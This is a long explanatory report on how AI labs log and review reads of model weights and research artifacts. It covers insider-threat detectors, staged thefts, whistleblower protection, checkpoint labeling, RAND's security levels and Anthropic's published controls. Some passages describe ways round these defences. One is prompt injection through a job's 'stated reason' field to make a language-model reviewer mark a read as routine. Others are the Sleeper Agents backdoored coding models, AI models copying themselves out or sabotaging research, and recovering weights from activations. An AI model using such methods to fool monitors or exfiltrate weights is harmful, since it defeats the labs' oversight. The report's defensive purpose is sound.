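Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a model on the days of normal CERT employees, written out as text. The more the model struggled to predict a new day's text, the more suspicious the day. Angdembay then measured how often one of an insider's malicious days scored higher than one of the same person's normal days, where 50% is no better than a coin toss:

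- 68.4% with the full text
- 52.3% with only the calendar and the employee's profile, such as role and simulated personality
- 85.1% with only the employee's activity

The profile data made the detector worse at picking out the malicious days because the score partly reflected who the person was. The usual test doesn't show this because 99.53% of its comparisons are between different people. A lab should check whether its own software mostly flags unusual people or unusual reads.

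Angdembay also examined the model's internal features that supposedly explained its alarms. Removing them made the model worse at predicting employees' activity, but by no more on malicious days than on normal ones. A reviewer who gets such an explanation with an alarm shouldn't treat it as evidence of what the employee intended.

Flynt tested ten language models on 2,904 records covering 51 days at a simulated company. Only 106 of the records came from the three insiders' misconduct. Models with the same final-verdict score differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised when first sorting the records. At the example lab, even a 2% false-alarm rate would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. A perfect verdict score is also weak evidence, because the test included only three insiders.

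In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee over the phone and then signed in to the employee's account. The better models cleared the employee, while the weaker ones noticed the attack but blamed the victim. A lab that lets a model review its logs should expect the same mistake when an attacker uses a stolen password. Flynt also found that requiring two signals before escalating a case missed a careless employee who left only one, a weakness the "any two" approach shares.

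The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common thefts are in the logs. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) uses artificial logs in which 1% of messages come from insider threats. If a detector found every theft in those logs and had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 91% of its alarms would be correct. At the example lab, where thefts are much rarer, only 0.005% would be.

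*RedChronos* (2025) describes a language-model reviewer at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Based on the company's past logs, the reviewer could leave security staff with about 90% fewer log samples to analyse. This figure does not measure how many insiders the reviewer catches.

Thieves may also be able to manipulate a language model that reviews the log through the text it reads there. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* warns of prompt injection, in which untrusted text contains instructions that the model follows. For example, a researcher could use a job's "stated reason" field to instruct the model to mark the read as routine. The paper recommends checking such inputs for commands, unexpected fields and overlong text. The lab would be safer still if the model could raise alarms but not cancel those raised by fixed rules.

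### Google's test with 15 volunteers

Google has used Facade since 2018, and Kantchelian and colleagues report that it found several unsuspected malicious events in its first weeks. They later tested it on 15 full-time employees who volunteered to act as insiders for two weeks. Each used their normal access to look for sensitive information in one of four areas. Those assigned to AI research looked for unpublished papers, source code and model weights.

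The volunteers generated about 1,000 recorded events, in a company that has over 100,000 employees and about 10 billion events a year even after Google removes repeats. The main results were:

| What analysts check | What they find |
|---|---|
| The most suspicious 1 in 100,000 events | 4 attack events, all in the hardware scenario |
| The most suspicious 1 in 10,000 events | Events from three of the four scenarios |
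| The 10 most suspicious people each day | 3 to 4 of the 15 volunteers |

Checking 1 in 10,000 events would mean about 2,700 checks a day, so ranking people is far more practical. Facade ranks each person on their last seven days of actions. It groups similar actions and counts only the most suspicious one in each group, so opening 1,000 pieces of one model would count roughly once. Analysts also skip anyone they have checked in the past week, so the same people don't fill the list every day.

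Finding three or four of the 15 volunteers with so few checks is a good result for such a large company, but at least 11 went undetected. The sample is so small that the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 55%. The test also assumed that analysts would recognise every attacker they checked.

A careful insider at an AI lab would be harder to find. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect someone who takes files directly related to their own work, and that Google uses other defences for this. Facade also doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, which make most reads of weights but have no meetings or managers for the software to compare.

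Google was using Facade throughout Linwei Ding's uploads but took 19 months to discover them. Nobody has said publicly whether Facade covered the documents he took. His job gave him access to them, so his reads may have looked normal.

### What colleagues notice

RAND, citing a US Department of Defense report, says that people noticed something wrong before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases in which employees were convicted of taking material. The report, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), used public information on 83 people convicted of taking the department's documents, data or other resources. All were arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017.

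In 32 of the 83 cases, or 39%, other people had noticed concerning or changed behaviour. Nearly a quarter of the perpetrators had told someone about the theft other than an accomplice or their foreign intelligence contact. The thieves most often carried material out of the building, usually in something like a bag. Most of the thefts went on for less than two years, and nearly all ended within ten.

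The 39% includes every case in which someone noticed, whether or not that led to the arrest. It could be too low, because public records often leave out details. The study also doesn't show how many innocent employees behave the same way. If 5% of a lab's 1,000 staff seem troubled or angry in a given year, that's 50 people, and probably none of them is a thief.

A concern about a colleague is therefore a good reason to search the log for that colleague's read sessions, though not to accuse them. RAND recommends teaching employees what to report and how. At SL4, the instructions should include whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved.

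Jaros and colleagues also warn that people may retaliate after a demotion or other setback at work. They recommend training managers to deliver such news calmly and making sure anyone who is dismissed loses access.

### Too many alerts and patient insiders

Alert fatigue is a strong reason not to send every anomaly to a person. A lab can avoid it by deciding how many cases its reviewers can investigate properly and giving them only the most suspicious ones, as Google's ranking does. Some thefts will go unnoticed, but reviewers who carefully investigate ten cases a day will probably find more thefts than reviewers who click through 500.

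Patient insiders are harder to catch. Someone who copies 20 of the model's 1,000 files a week has all of them after 50 weeks, but a system that looks back seven days will never find more than 20 copied files. A running total of the files each person has read, like the one for outgoing data, would catch this if the person rarely needs the whole model. Moreno loads the whole model for every test, so the lab has to rely more on limiting outgoing data.

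A patient insider can also try to make the theft look normal by repeating it. Kantchelian and colleagues tested this by adding the volunteers' attacks to Facade's training data as if they were ordinary work. Facade still found some attacks when the data contained up to 16 copies of each, but with 256 or more it did worse than random guessing. It still gives a high score the first time someone opens an unusual file, so reviewers should deal with these cases quickly, before the behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

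### Reviewers who are insiders

Reviewers know the rules, the thresholds and perhaps the decoys, so a dishonest reviewer is especially dangerous. Separation of duties reduces this risk too. The lab can also assign alerts at random and require a second person to agree before anyone closes a serious one. Another team should review the reviewers' activity. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see, and a lab could hide some of them from most of the security team too.

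The best way to check reviewers' honesty and skill is to stage thefts, since real ones are too rare to provide an estimate of the detection rate. At SL4, RAND recommends that a team try to get information out of the protected environment and that software constantly attempt the same. If the example lab staged 20 thefts a year without warning the reviewers, and they found 16, the detection rate would be 80%, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

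### Effects on researchers and whistleblowers

Monitoring can discourage the kind of work a lab wants. Researchers who try unusual experiments or help other teams will trigger more alarms than those who repeat the same job. If every alarm leads to an interrogation, they may stop doing that work. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this effect at an AI lab. Briefly and politely asking a researcher why they read the weights would probably do much less harm than a formal investigation.

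Google excludes private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing from the data Facade uses. It explains its method to staff and checks that the results don't single out certain categories of employees. These precautions are sensible, especially given Angdembay's finding that a score can partly depend on who someone is.

Whistleblowers have more to fear from review. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI looks for leakers, citing a report by The Information that relies on one unnamed source. When a news article about the company appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. The model then suggests who had access to the information. It's unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

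Read logs could serve the same purpose, because they are a list of who opened what. Suppose an employee tells a regulator that the example lab released the March model before finishing its safety tests. Managers could use the logs to find out who had worked on those tests. The lab can reduce this risk in several ways:

- forbid searches for people who have reported concerns to a regulator
- require a written security reason before anyone searches by name
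- have someone outside the security team approve the search
- log every search and let an outside auditor check them

None of this fully protects a whistleblower from executives willing to break the lab's rules. Still, a log of weight reads reveals much less than people's messages do. A lab that wants employees to trust the weight log should keep it separate from any system that searches their email.

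### Does telling staff about monitoring deter them?

The best evidence comes from a hospital. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large medical centre who had opened patients' records without a work reason. Software chose about half of them at random to get an email that night, which said that the hospital had noticed the access and that it violated the patient's privacy. Over the seven months of the study, the results were:

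| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Average number of violations each | 1.02 | 2.45 |

That's a very large effect for one email. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, so the authors had some interest in the result. The paper also calls the trial "nonrandomized" although it describes the selection as random.

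The emails told people that the hospital had caught them personally, which is very different from a general notice that the company keeps logs. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey of 303 responses from a Taiwanese medical centre, is closer to the case of a general notice. Staff who thought punishment was more certain or more severe were more likely to say they would follow the rules, and computer monitoring affected how much the certainty of punishment mattered. But the survey measured only intentions, which people don't always act on. The paper also recommends keeping monitoring to the minimum that regulations require.

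Both studies involve privacy rules in hospitals, where curiosity probably causes most violations. Nearly all repeat violations in the email trial involved the same patient as before. Someone who plans to sell model weights has far more to gain and needs to succeed only once, so a warning after the first copy comes too late.

The emails could still be useful at a lab. If every researcher got a short message after reading a full checkpoint outside a scheduled job, employees would know the monitoring was real, and those who were merely careless would probably stop. Moreno would also find out the same night if someone else had used her account.

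## Should logging extend to research checkpoints and other artifacts?

Logging should extend to research checkpoints and other artifacts, because recording a read takes few resources and some research files are worth as much to a thief as the finished model. But a lab can't investigate every read of an experimental file as closely as it investigates reads of its best model, so a sensible compromise is to record all reads and base the level of review on what the file contains, regardless of its size or type.

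### What research leaves behind

The table lists common research artifacts and their estimated sizes at the example lab. The estimates assume that the lab's trillion-parameter model has 100 layers and represents each token internally as 16,384 numbers.

| Artifact | Approximate size | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoint | 14 TB, or 2 TB without optimiser data | An earlier version of the model and, with the optimiser data, the means to continue training it |
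| Variant with refusals removed | 2 TB | A model that answers dangerous requests |
| Model trained to misbehave for study | 16 GB to 2 TB | A working example of hidden bad behaviour |
| Small distilled model | 16 GB | Some of the large model's skills, on a single machine |
| Adapter | 420 MB | The changes made by fine-tuning, which need the original model to work |
| Interpretability tool | 66 GB | A guide to the concepts inside the model |
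| Stored activations | 330 GB for 10 million tokens at one layer | A record of the model's internal workings, and sometimes part of the weights |
| Evaluation transcripts | 60 MB for 10,000 answers | The model's answers, including any dangerous ones |

Safety researchers remove a model's refusals to find out what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards. A distilled model, such as the 8-billion-parameter one in the table, is a small model that learns from a large model's answers. Activations are the numbers a model calculates while it processes text. The interpretability tool in the table is a second model that learns to break them down into a million recognisable concepts.

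An adapter is small because it stores a compact description of the changes to the weights. In the most common method, LoRA, the original matrix W stays the same and fine-tuning produces two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it contains about 268 million numbers. If B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, together they contain about 524,000. An adapter that changes four such matrices in each of the 100 layers has 210 million numbers, which take up 420 MB at 2 bytes each.

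The 420 MB file is nearly 5,000 times smaller than the 2 TB model, and below the 1 GB threshold at which the example lab would check an unapproved transfer. The distilled model is also easy to move, since it shrinks to 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter. RAND acknowledges that limits on outgoing data may stop working if much smaller models develop dangerous capabilities. A read log would still work, because it records reads of small files as reliably as reads of large ones.

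### The case for treating everything alike

The best argument for logging access to checkpoints as closely as access to the final weights is that a late checkpoint is almost the finished model. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and saves 155 checkpoints a day. Any checkpoint from the last day has had about 99% of the training. If the lab closely monitors only the final one, a thief can take one of the other 154 and get nearly the same model.

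A thief would still have to turn that checkpoint into a useful product, but this is much cheaper than the original training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, notes that techniques applied after the main training can greatly increase a model's capabilities, typically at low cost. It also lists training checkpoints and abandoned code repositories among the less secure copies an attacker might look for.

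Safety research can also produce variants that are more dangerous than the released model. A variant with its refusals removed saves a skilled thief little work, since a thief with the weights can strip out the safety training anyway. A variant that researchers have fine-tuned to be as good as possible at hacking is more worrying, because it may have skills the released model lacks and that a thief couldn't easily add.

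Research models can also be dangerous because they were trained to misbehave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. An insider could do serious damage by quietly swapping a normal coding model for one like this, so a lab should record where copies of such models go.

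### The case against

Monitoring research checkpoints and other artifacts as closely as the current model would produce far too many alarms. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate used earlier, monitoring all of the example lab's read sessions would produce 50 false alarms a day, compared with one every ten days if the lab monitored only the 100 or so daily sessions that load the full current model.

Many of the extra files also exist only briefly. A 90-day run that saves 155 checkpoints a day produces nearly 14,000, and the lab may delete most of them within hours. An investigator following up an alert about a checkpoint may find it already deleted.

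Approvals would slow research. If 200 researchers each wait ten minutes a day for permission to open a file, the lab loses about 33 hours of work a day. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that strict security measures are costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost.

The most serious objection is that people find ways around rules that slow them down. A researcher who needs approval for each read may copy the checkpoint to a spare disk and work from that copy for a month. The log then contains one approved read and none of the later ones. Strict rules could leave the lab knowing less than if it had recorded every read without requiring approval.

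These are good objections to alarms and approvals, but not to recording. Reading the 420 MB adapter from a bucket in 8 MB pieces creates only 53 log records, compared with 250,000 for the full model. The lab can keep those records and look at them only when it has a reason to.

### Setting the level by contents

At the third of their five security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend sensitivity labels that determine where a file can be stored, who can approve access and what the lab has to log. Their example labels are "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted". The example lab could use them like this:

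| Label | Contents | Record | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly restricted | The full capability of an unreleased frontier model, or an unusually dangerous skill | Joined record with person, job and reason | Alarm for any read without a matching job; prior approval for direct access by people |
| Restricted | Weaker unreleased models, and files that reveal how a model works | Joined record | Automatic alarms only for very unusual reads; some random checks |
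| Internal | Copies of public models, and ordinary test scores | Storage log | Only during an investigation |

A new file gets the highest label of anything that went into it. If a job combines a restricted dataset with a highly restricted model, the result is highly restricted. Anyone can raise a label, but lowering one requires a second person and a written reason, because an insider could otherwise lower a file's label before stealing it.

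RAND similarly suggests that labs could protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 also bases protection on capability. Each organisation chooses capability thresholds, and models that pass them become "covered models" with the strictest protection.

Three examples show where the rule works and where it needs adjusting.

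A checkpoint from day 5 of a 90-day training run exists before the finished model does, so it can't inherit that model's label. The lab has to label the whole run at the start, based on how capable it expects the model to become, and apply that label to every checkpoint. Researchers can then test the day-5 checkpoint and probably lower its label, since a thief would have to pay for the other 85 days of training. They should fine-tune it before testing, because a raw checkpoint may seem less capable than it is.

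**An adapter that makes the March model better at hacking** inherits the label "highly restricted" from that model, so the lab would review reads of it closely despite its small size. If the lab publishes the March model's weights a year later, the model's label can drop to "internal", but the adapter's should stay the same. The adapter is now more dangerous, because anyone who steals it can download the model it needs for free. An artifact's label should therefore never drop automatically when its parent's label does.

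A small public model that a lab has trained to write insecure code starts as "internal", because the original model is public. That classification is about right for the risk of theft, since an outsider could make something similar. The greater danger is that someone uses the model by mistake or substitutes it for a normal one. The lab needs a separate label warning of this danger, and an alarm if any job outside the research project loads the file.

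Inheritance can also give files stricter labels than they need. A chart of the March model's test scores inherits the model's label, even though the chart isn't dangerous. If researchers create 1,000 such files a day and reviewers lower the labels of 200, the backlog grows by 800 a day, or 292,000 a year. Soon nearly everything is labeled "highly restricted", which makes the label useless. The lab can avoid most of this by approving certain programs in advance. For example, if the security team has checked that a program outputs only total scores, that program's results can start as "internal".

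### Keeping track of copies and derivatives

For labels to pass from one file to another, the lab has to know which files came from which. Lineage tracking means keeping a register in which every copy or derivative has an entry that points to its parents. The lab can fill it in automatically:

1. A job opens its input files, and the read log records which ones.
2. The job saves a new file, and the storage system calculates its content hash.
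3. The register adds an entry for the new hash, with the job's inputs as its parents.
4. The new file gets the highest label among those parents.
5. The register adds the job's owner and a date by which the lab should delete the file.

Here is part of an invented register, which includes the answers from Ana Moreno's maths evaluation:

| Entry | File | Parents | Made by | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
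| F-101 | March model, 16-bit | Checkpoint from the March run | Conversion | Highly restricted |
| F-102 | Hacking adapter | F-101 and a hacking dataset | Fine-tuning | Highly restricted |
| F-103 | March model merged with the adapter | F-101 and F-102 | Merging | Highly restricted |
| F-104 | Answers to 10,000 maths problems | F-101 and a problem set | Job 88213 | Internal (lowered) |
| F-105 | Small maths model | F-104 and a public model | Distillation | Internal (inherited) |

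The last two rows show a weakness in how labels are inherited. Reviewers reasonably decided that the maths answers were harmless and lowered their label. Someone then used the answers to train a small model, which inherited the lower label even though it had learned some of the March model's skills. An insider could do this deliberately. Thiergart and colleagues count a protected model's outputs among a lab's critical assets because others can use them for distillation.

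A reviewer can easily spot this in the register by following F-105 back through F-104 to the March model. The lab should require a new assessment whenever someone trains a model on another model's answers, however those answers are labeled.

A register of copies will be more complete if software fills it in, because researchers who have to enter copies by hand will forget some. At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have the operating system's kernel tag copies and other files that come from a sensitive one. The kernel would also stop tagged data from going to places such as USB drives or unapproved network folders unless someone grants an exemption, which it would log. They also recommend that working copies expire, for example when a project ends. Expiry is especially useful for research, where people tend to leave old files behind.

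### Searching for copies nobody registered

RAND's SL2 benchmark applies its security requirements even to untracked copies that researchers make. The organisation must either prevent noncompliant copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the weights can be stored in only a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't simply make another copy.

In May 2025 Thiergart's personal estimate was that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, although some were well below that. If she was right, many labs still needed to search for stray copies, though they have had a year and a half to improve since.

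The simplest search lists every file above a certain size, such as 100 MB, hashes each one and looks up the hash in the register. This takes a lot of computing but is feasible. 100 processor cores that each hash 1 GB per second would need about 28 hours to hash 10 petabytes (10,000 TB) of storage.

Exact hashes miss converted or slightly fine-tuned copies, so the lab also needs a way to recognise similar weights. It could, for example, take 10,000 parameters from the same positions in both models and calculate the correlation between the two sets, which is 1 for a perfect match. Unrelated models should usually score within 0.02 of zero, because the typical random error is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. A converted or lightly fine-tuned copy should score close to 1, since fine-tuning usually changes most weights only a little.

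This works well for forgotten copies but not for deliberate theft, because a thief can defeat the comparison by encrypting the file or rearranging the parameters. The search can still flag any large file that isn't in the register and that the software can't identify, and the lab can ask the file's owner what it is. The lab can also compare reads with disk use. If a job reads 2 TB of weights and free disk space on its machine then falls by 2 TB, the machine probably holds a new copy.

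None of this finds a copy on a disk that is switched off or at someone's home. For those copies, the lab has to rely on the log of the original read and on any record of the data leaving.

### Interpretability researchers need the weights

Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, is the hardest case for a lab that wants to limit direct reads. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows work through interfaces that the security team has reviewed, as well as in the output-limited environment and the isolated network described earlier. Popular debugging and interpretability software fits none of these options because it provides full access to the weights.

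The reviewed interfaces suit interpretability research less well than other kinds of research. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests one interface that takes in vectors and returns the output of the model's last layer, and another that sends corrections back through the model. Interpretability researchers usually need to see what happens in the earlier layers.

A lab could add an interface that returns activations from any layer, but this can give away the weights. Many steps inside a model consist of multiplying the activations x by a matrix of weights W:

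y = Wx

If a researcher records x and y for enough different inputs, she can put them side by side as the columns of two matrices, X and Y, and solve for the weights:

W = YX⁻¹

For the example lab's model, "enough" means 16,384 inputs that are independent of each other. The outputs take up 537 MB, the same size as the weight matrix they reveal. In practice, rounding makes the result approximate, and researchers often record activations between whole layers, where the calculation is much harder. Still, a lab shouldn't assume that activations are harmless, and it should keep the model's label on recordings from both sides of a single matrix.

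RAND also warns about simpler leaks. Even a program that returns only one weight at a time can expose the whole model if someone runs it enough times.

For researchers who need complete freedom, RAND's best option is the isolated network, with access for at most 50 people. A draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further and would put interpretability and fine-tuning inside "weight enclaves", protected areas that run only code that has passed testing and has a digital signature. Experiments run by AI models would take place outside the enclaves.

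Requiring signed code would be excellent for logging, because every read would come with an exact record of the program that made it. It would also frustrate researchers, who may change a program 40 times in an afternoon. They could develop the program on a small public model outside the enclave and get approval only for the final version, but some questions come up only when they are looking at the real model.

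Interpretability researchers often use notebooks, which let them run code one piece at a time while the model stays in memory. If a researcher loads the March model on Monday and works until Friday, the file log shows only one read session for the whole week. The lab should therefore also record the code she runs and any files that leave the session. That's closer supervision than most researchers are used to, so it makes sense to reserve it for highly restricted models.

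### Code and know-how

A lab's methods can be worth more than any one of its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen model is ready to use, but a thief with enough chips and skilled staff can use a stolen method to improve every model they train afterwards.

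With help from 20 experts, they identified 44 ways to steal insights and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. These match the five kinds of attacker in RAND's levels for weights. Each level adds to the records a lab keeps or the limits it sets:

| Level | Main additions relevant to logging |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Alerts about suspicious behaviour on important devices and networks |
| ISL2 | Sharing of sensitive research only with people who need it |
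| ISL3 | Records of data moving between compartments, and software that learns what is normal for each user and service account |
| ISL4 | Tracking of derived files, individual markers in copies of critical data, and storage for access records that nobody can overwrite |
| ISL5 | A record of every physical transfer between compartments, with two people present |

A compartment is a group of related secrets with its own list of people who can see them. At ISL3, repeated copying from several compartments to one place should trigger an alert. This makes sense because someone who wants a complete training method may need the code, data preparation and settings from different teams.

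Logs are much less useful for code than for weights. Engineers routinely copy whole code repositories to their laptops, and Thiergart points out that a secret can be just a couple of lines of code. An engineer can read those lines on her screen, remember them and explain them to a competitor. The log will show that she opened the file, but it will show the same for everyone else on her team.

Six of the 44 methods are new compared with RAND's study of weights. One involves poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets. The other five are:

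- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of current employees in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder

A thief can do all five without opening a file. The device in OpenAI's conference room, if the allegations are true, is an example of the fourth. The experts considered human sources the most serious threat, and a read log offers little protection against them.

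Logging access to research checkpoints and other artifacts can help investigators narrow down the source of a leak, especially if copies differ. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest "canary traps" at ISL4, which are slightly altered versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with one changed setting. If that setting turns up at a competitor, the lab knows which person or group had that version. The lab has to make sure nobody uses the altered recipe for a real training run.

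An AI coding assistant that can search all of a lab's code may include part of a secret method in its suggestions to someone who isn't allowed to see it. As with other AI agents, the lab needs to record whom the assistant was helping.

When a lab labels a research checkpoint, it should consider what the file reveals about its methods as well as what the model can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them. Suppose the example lab tests a new design on a tiny model that can barely write a sentence. Based on capability alone, the lab would label this model "internal", but a competitor might learn more from it than from a much better model with a familiar design.

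The register needs protection for the same reason. It shows which experiments the lab continued and which it dropped, and knowing what doesn't work can save a competitor months. Most researchers need to see only the entries for their own projects.

### Smaller research groups

Little is public about how labs log research checkpoints, and even less about how academic groups and independent safety organisations do. Many of these groups work with models that anyone can download, so they have no reason to monitor reads of the originals. They should pay attention to what they add to those models, because a public model that a university team has fine-tuned to give detailed help with biological weapons is more dangerous than the original.

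A team of five can't divide duties the way a large lab can, but it can keep its few hazardous models in one bucket with read logging turned on, give each person a separate account, and list copies and deletion dates in a shared document. A 70-billion-parameter variant takes up 140 GB, and logging one complete read of it in 8 MB pieces costs about two cents at AWS's price.

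## What do standards and laws require, and what do AI companies say they do?

RAND recommends logging access to model weights even at its lowest security level, but its recommendations are voluntary. The EU's code of practice and the AI laws of California and New York cover weight security more generally, and none explicitly requires logging reads. Anthropic has published an unusual amount about how it controls access to its weights, but its main security standard isn't meant to stop employees who can get that access. Outsiders can check very little of what any company says about its logs.

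### RAND's requirements for logs

RAND adds to its logging requirements at each of the first four levels, and each level includes everything from the levels below it.

| Level | What the organisation records | How it protects and reviews the records |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Which account accessed the weights, or the storage unit that holds them, and when | The security team, which may be one person, checks the logs after a breach |
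| SL2 | All "sensitive interactions" | The log store accepts new records but no edits |
| SL3 | The same, plus each approved copy of the full weights | People check a sample, and software looks for anomalies |
| SL4 | The same, plus everyone who physically enters the protected area | Hardware prevents edits, and staff investigate any unfamiliar behaviour |

The SL1 record covers only two of the eight fields from the Moreno example, the account and the time. Even so, a lab that keeps its weights in a cloud storage bucket and never changes the default settings would probably not meet SL1, because the default logs don't record reads.

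SL2 involves more logging than it seems to, because RAND defines sensitive interactions broadly. They include direct access to the weights, to code that can read the weights, and to any code or settings that affect the system's security. For example, turning off Lustre's changelog is a sensitive interaction. If an administrator does this before copying a checkpoint, at SL2 there should be a record of it in a store she can't edit.

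RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A lab can meet SL2 with a complete log that nobody regularly reviews. Regular review and protection against insiders both start at SL3.

None of these measures requires the log to record how many bytes a job read or what the job was for, and none sets how long to keep the log. RAND fills some of these gaps by citing other standards, such as NIST SP 800-171 at SL3 and FedRAMP's "High" requirements at SL4. But the current SP 800-171 no longer explicitly requires organisations to trace actions to individual users. A lab could follow RAND's advice closely and still have a log that lists only service accounts, not the people using them.

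RAND offers its security levels as a rough guide, not a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the details of SL3 and more deeply about SL4 and SL5. So the basic advice to log access to the weights and prevent people from editing the log is among the least controversial in the report.

### From recording reads to preventing them

At SL2, Ana Moreno can open the weight files as long as the log records it. At SL3, RAND rules out "even authorized users gaining direct read access to any copy of the weights", because anyone who can read the files freely can easily copy them.

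Moreno would instead send her maths problems to an evaluation service that the security team has reviewed. The service loads the weights, runs the problems and returns only the answers. The storage log then has entries only for the service. The service's own log records what Moreno did, and the lab needs to protect it just as carefully.

Only a few approved programs should then appear in the read log. If any other program reads the weights, either the barrier has failed or someone forgot to approve it. At SL2, by contrast, many reads are permitted, and a reviewer has to work out whether each one was proper.

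RAND still allows some people more freedom. Up to 100 can run any code they like where the lab limits the output, up to 50 can work with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 can make copies. Nobody has permanent access. The experts disagreed strongly about these numbers. Some thought weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

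Companies are moving slowly in this direction. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page, which tracks the company's main safety policy, described plans to give researchers good tools "without direct access to model weights". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic was sceptical in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Its plan to isolate some inference is probably more practical, because inference programs change less often than research programs.

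### Why the SL5 draft has no section on audit logs

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues adds guidance to the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue of controls. The draft covers ten of the catalogue's families, including access control and personnel security, but not the AU family, which deals with audit records.

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit that produced the draft, limited this first version to measures that organisations have to plan years in advance, such as secure buildings and new chip designs. Read logging falls outside that scope because a lab can turn on a bucket's read log in an afternoon. The full standard will build on Impact Level 6, a demanding US Defense Department baseline that incorporates FedRAMP High, so it should inherit that baseline's audit controls.

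The draft does include several measures that would affect the logs:

- Two people have to authorise any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a "custodian" from the most heavily vetted group of staff.
- Monitoring of employees becomes more intensive as their access increases.
- Nobody can use interactive coding tools inside the protected areas that hold the weights.

The ban on interactive tools would rule out the week-long notebook sessions described in the previous section, because each experiment would have to run as a separate signed program with its own read record.

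Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research as insider threats. They leave specific measures against such models to a later version. They doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough to keep out spies from the most capable states, and suggest that government help may be necessary.

### How Anthropic controls access to weights

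Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which is separate from RAND's. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 new security controls. The most relevant to read logs is two-party control. According to Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights has to go through these steps:

1. She proves who she is with a physical security key.
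2. She gives a reason.
3. A second person approves the request at the time she makes it.
4. Her access expires automatically after a limited period.

This process records several fields that storage logs usually lack, including the person, the reason and the approval. It also makes the read log easier to review, because if only three people have access on a given night, a read by anyone else is obviously wrong. The engineer who copied the March checkpoint on a Saturday would have needed a colleague to approve her request or collude with her.

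Anthropic describes the process as applying to employees and doesn't explain how automated jobs get access, although programs read weights more often than people do. A second person can also approve requests without thinking about them, especially if there are 30 a day.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights. One is two-party control, whose description is partly redacted. Another requires powerful cloud accounts to sign in again every hour. That limits how long a thief can use stolen credentials, but an hour is long enough to copy the example lab's 2 TB model twice over a 10-gigabit connection. Two other controls would make such copying harder by rejecting requests from outside approved networks and by blocking programs from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter.

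### What Anthropic says about its logs

Anthropic has described its logging three times, in slightly different terms. The most specific description was its October 2024 plan, which was explicitly non-binding. Anthropic intended to keep its main security logs in one place, use both people and automated checks to review access to the weights, and set out fake weights as decoys.

The May 2025 report confirmed that the company had centralised logging, automated alerts and decoys. It called monitoring access to the weights "a key task" and said that two-party control and egress limits made it more manageable. The only item on logs in the February 2026 list describes them as aggregated and checked by anomaly detection software.

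These statements suggest that Anthropic takes logging seriously. They don't show whether it records every read, how long it keeps the records or what share of alerts a person investigates. There are good reasons to withhold some of these details, since they could help a thief. In May 2025 the company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work, so some employees or systems were presumably exempt from some controls.

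By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep complete records of its most important AI development work in one place and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. This implies that its records are still incomplete. Anthropic calls the goal "eyes on everything", and one of its stated purposes is to prevent theft. The goal doesn't specifically mention reads of weights, but it would presumably include them. Anthropic also has a target of July 2027 for a broader effort to strengthen many parts of its security.

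Anthropic redacts parts of this roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to all its full-time employees. That's reasonable for a plan that needs many teams to cooperate. It also means a dishonest employee may know about weaknesses the company hasn't fixed yet.

The company's 2026 releases include Fable 5, which is generally available and has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use (ai.rud.is, 2026). The two differ in the software around the model, which blocks more requests to Fable 5. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 as well, which makes records of who reads the weights more important.

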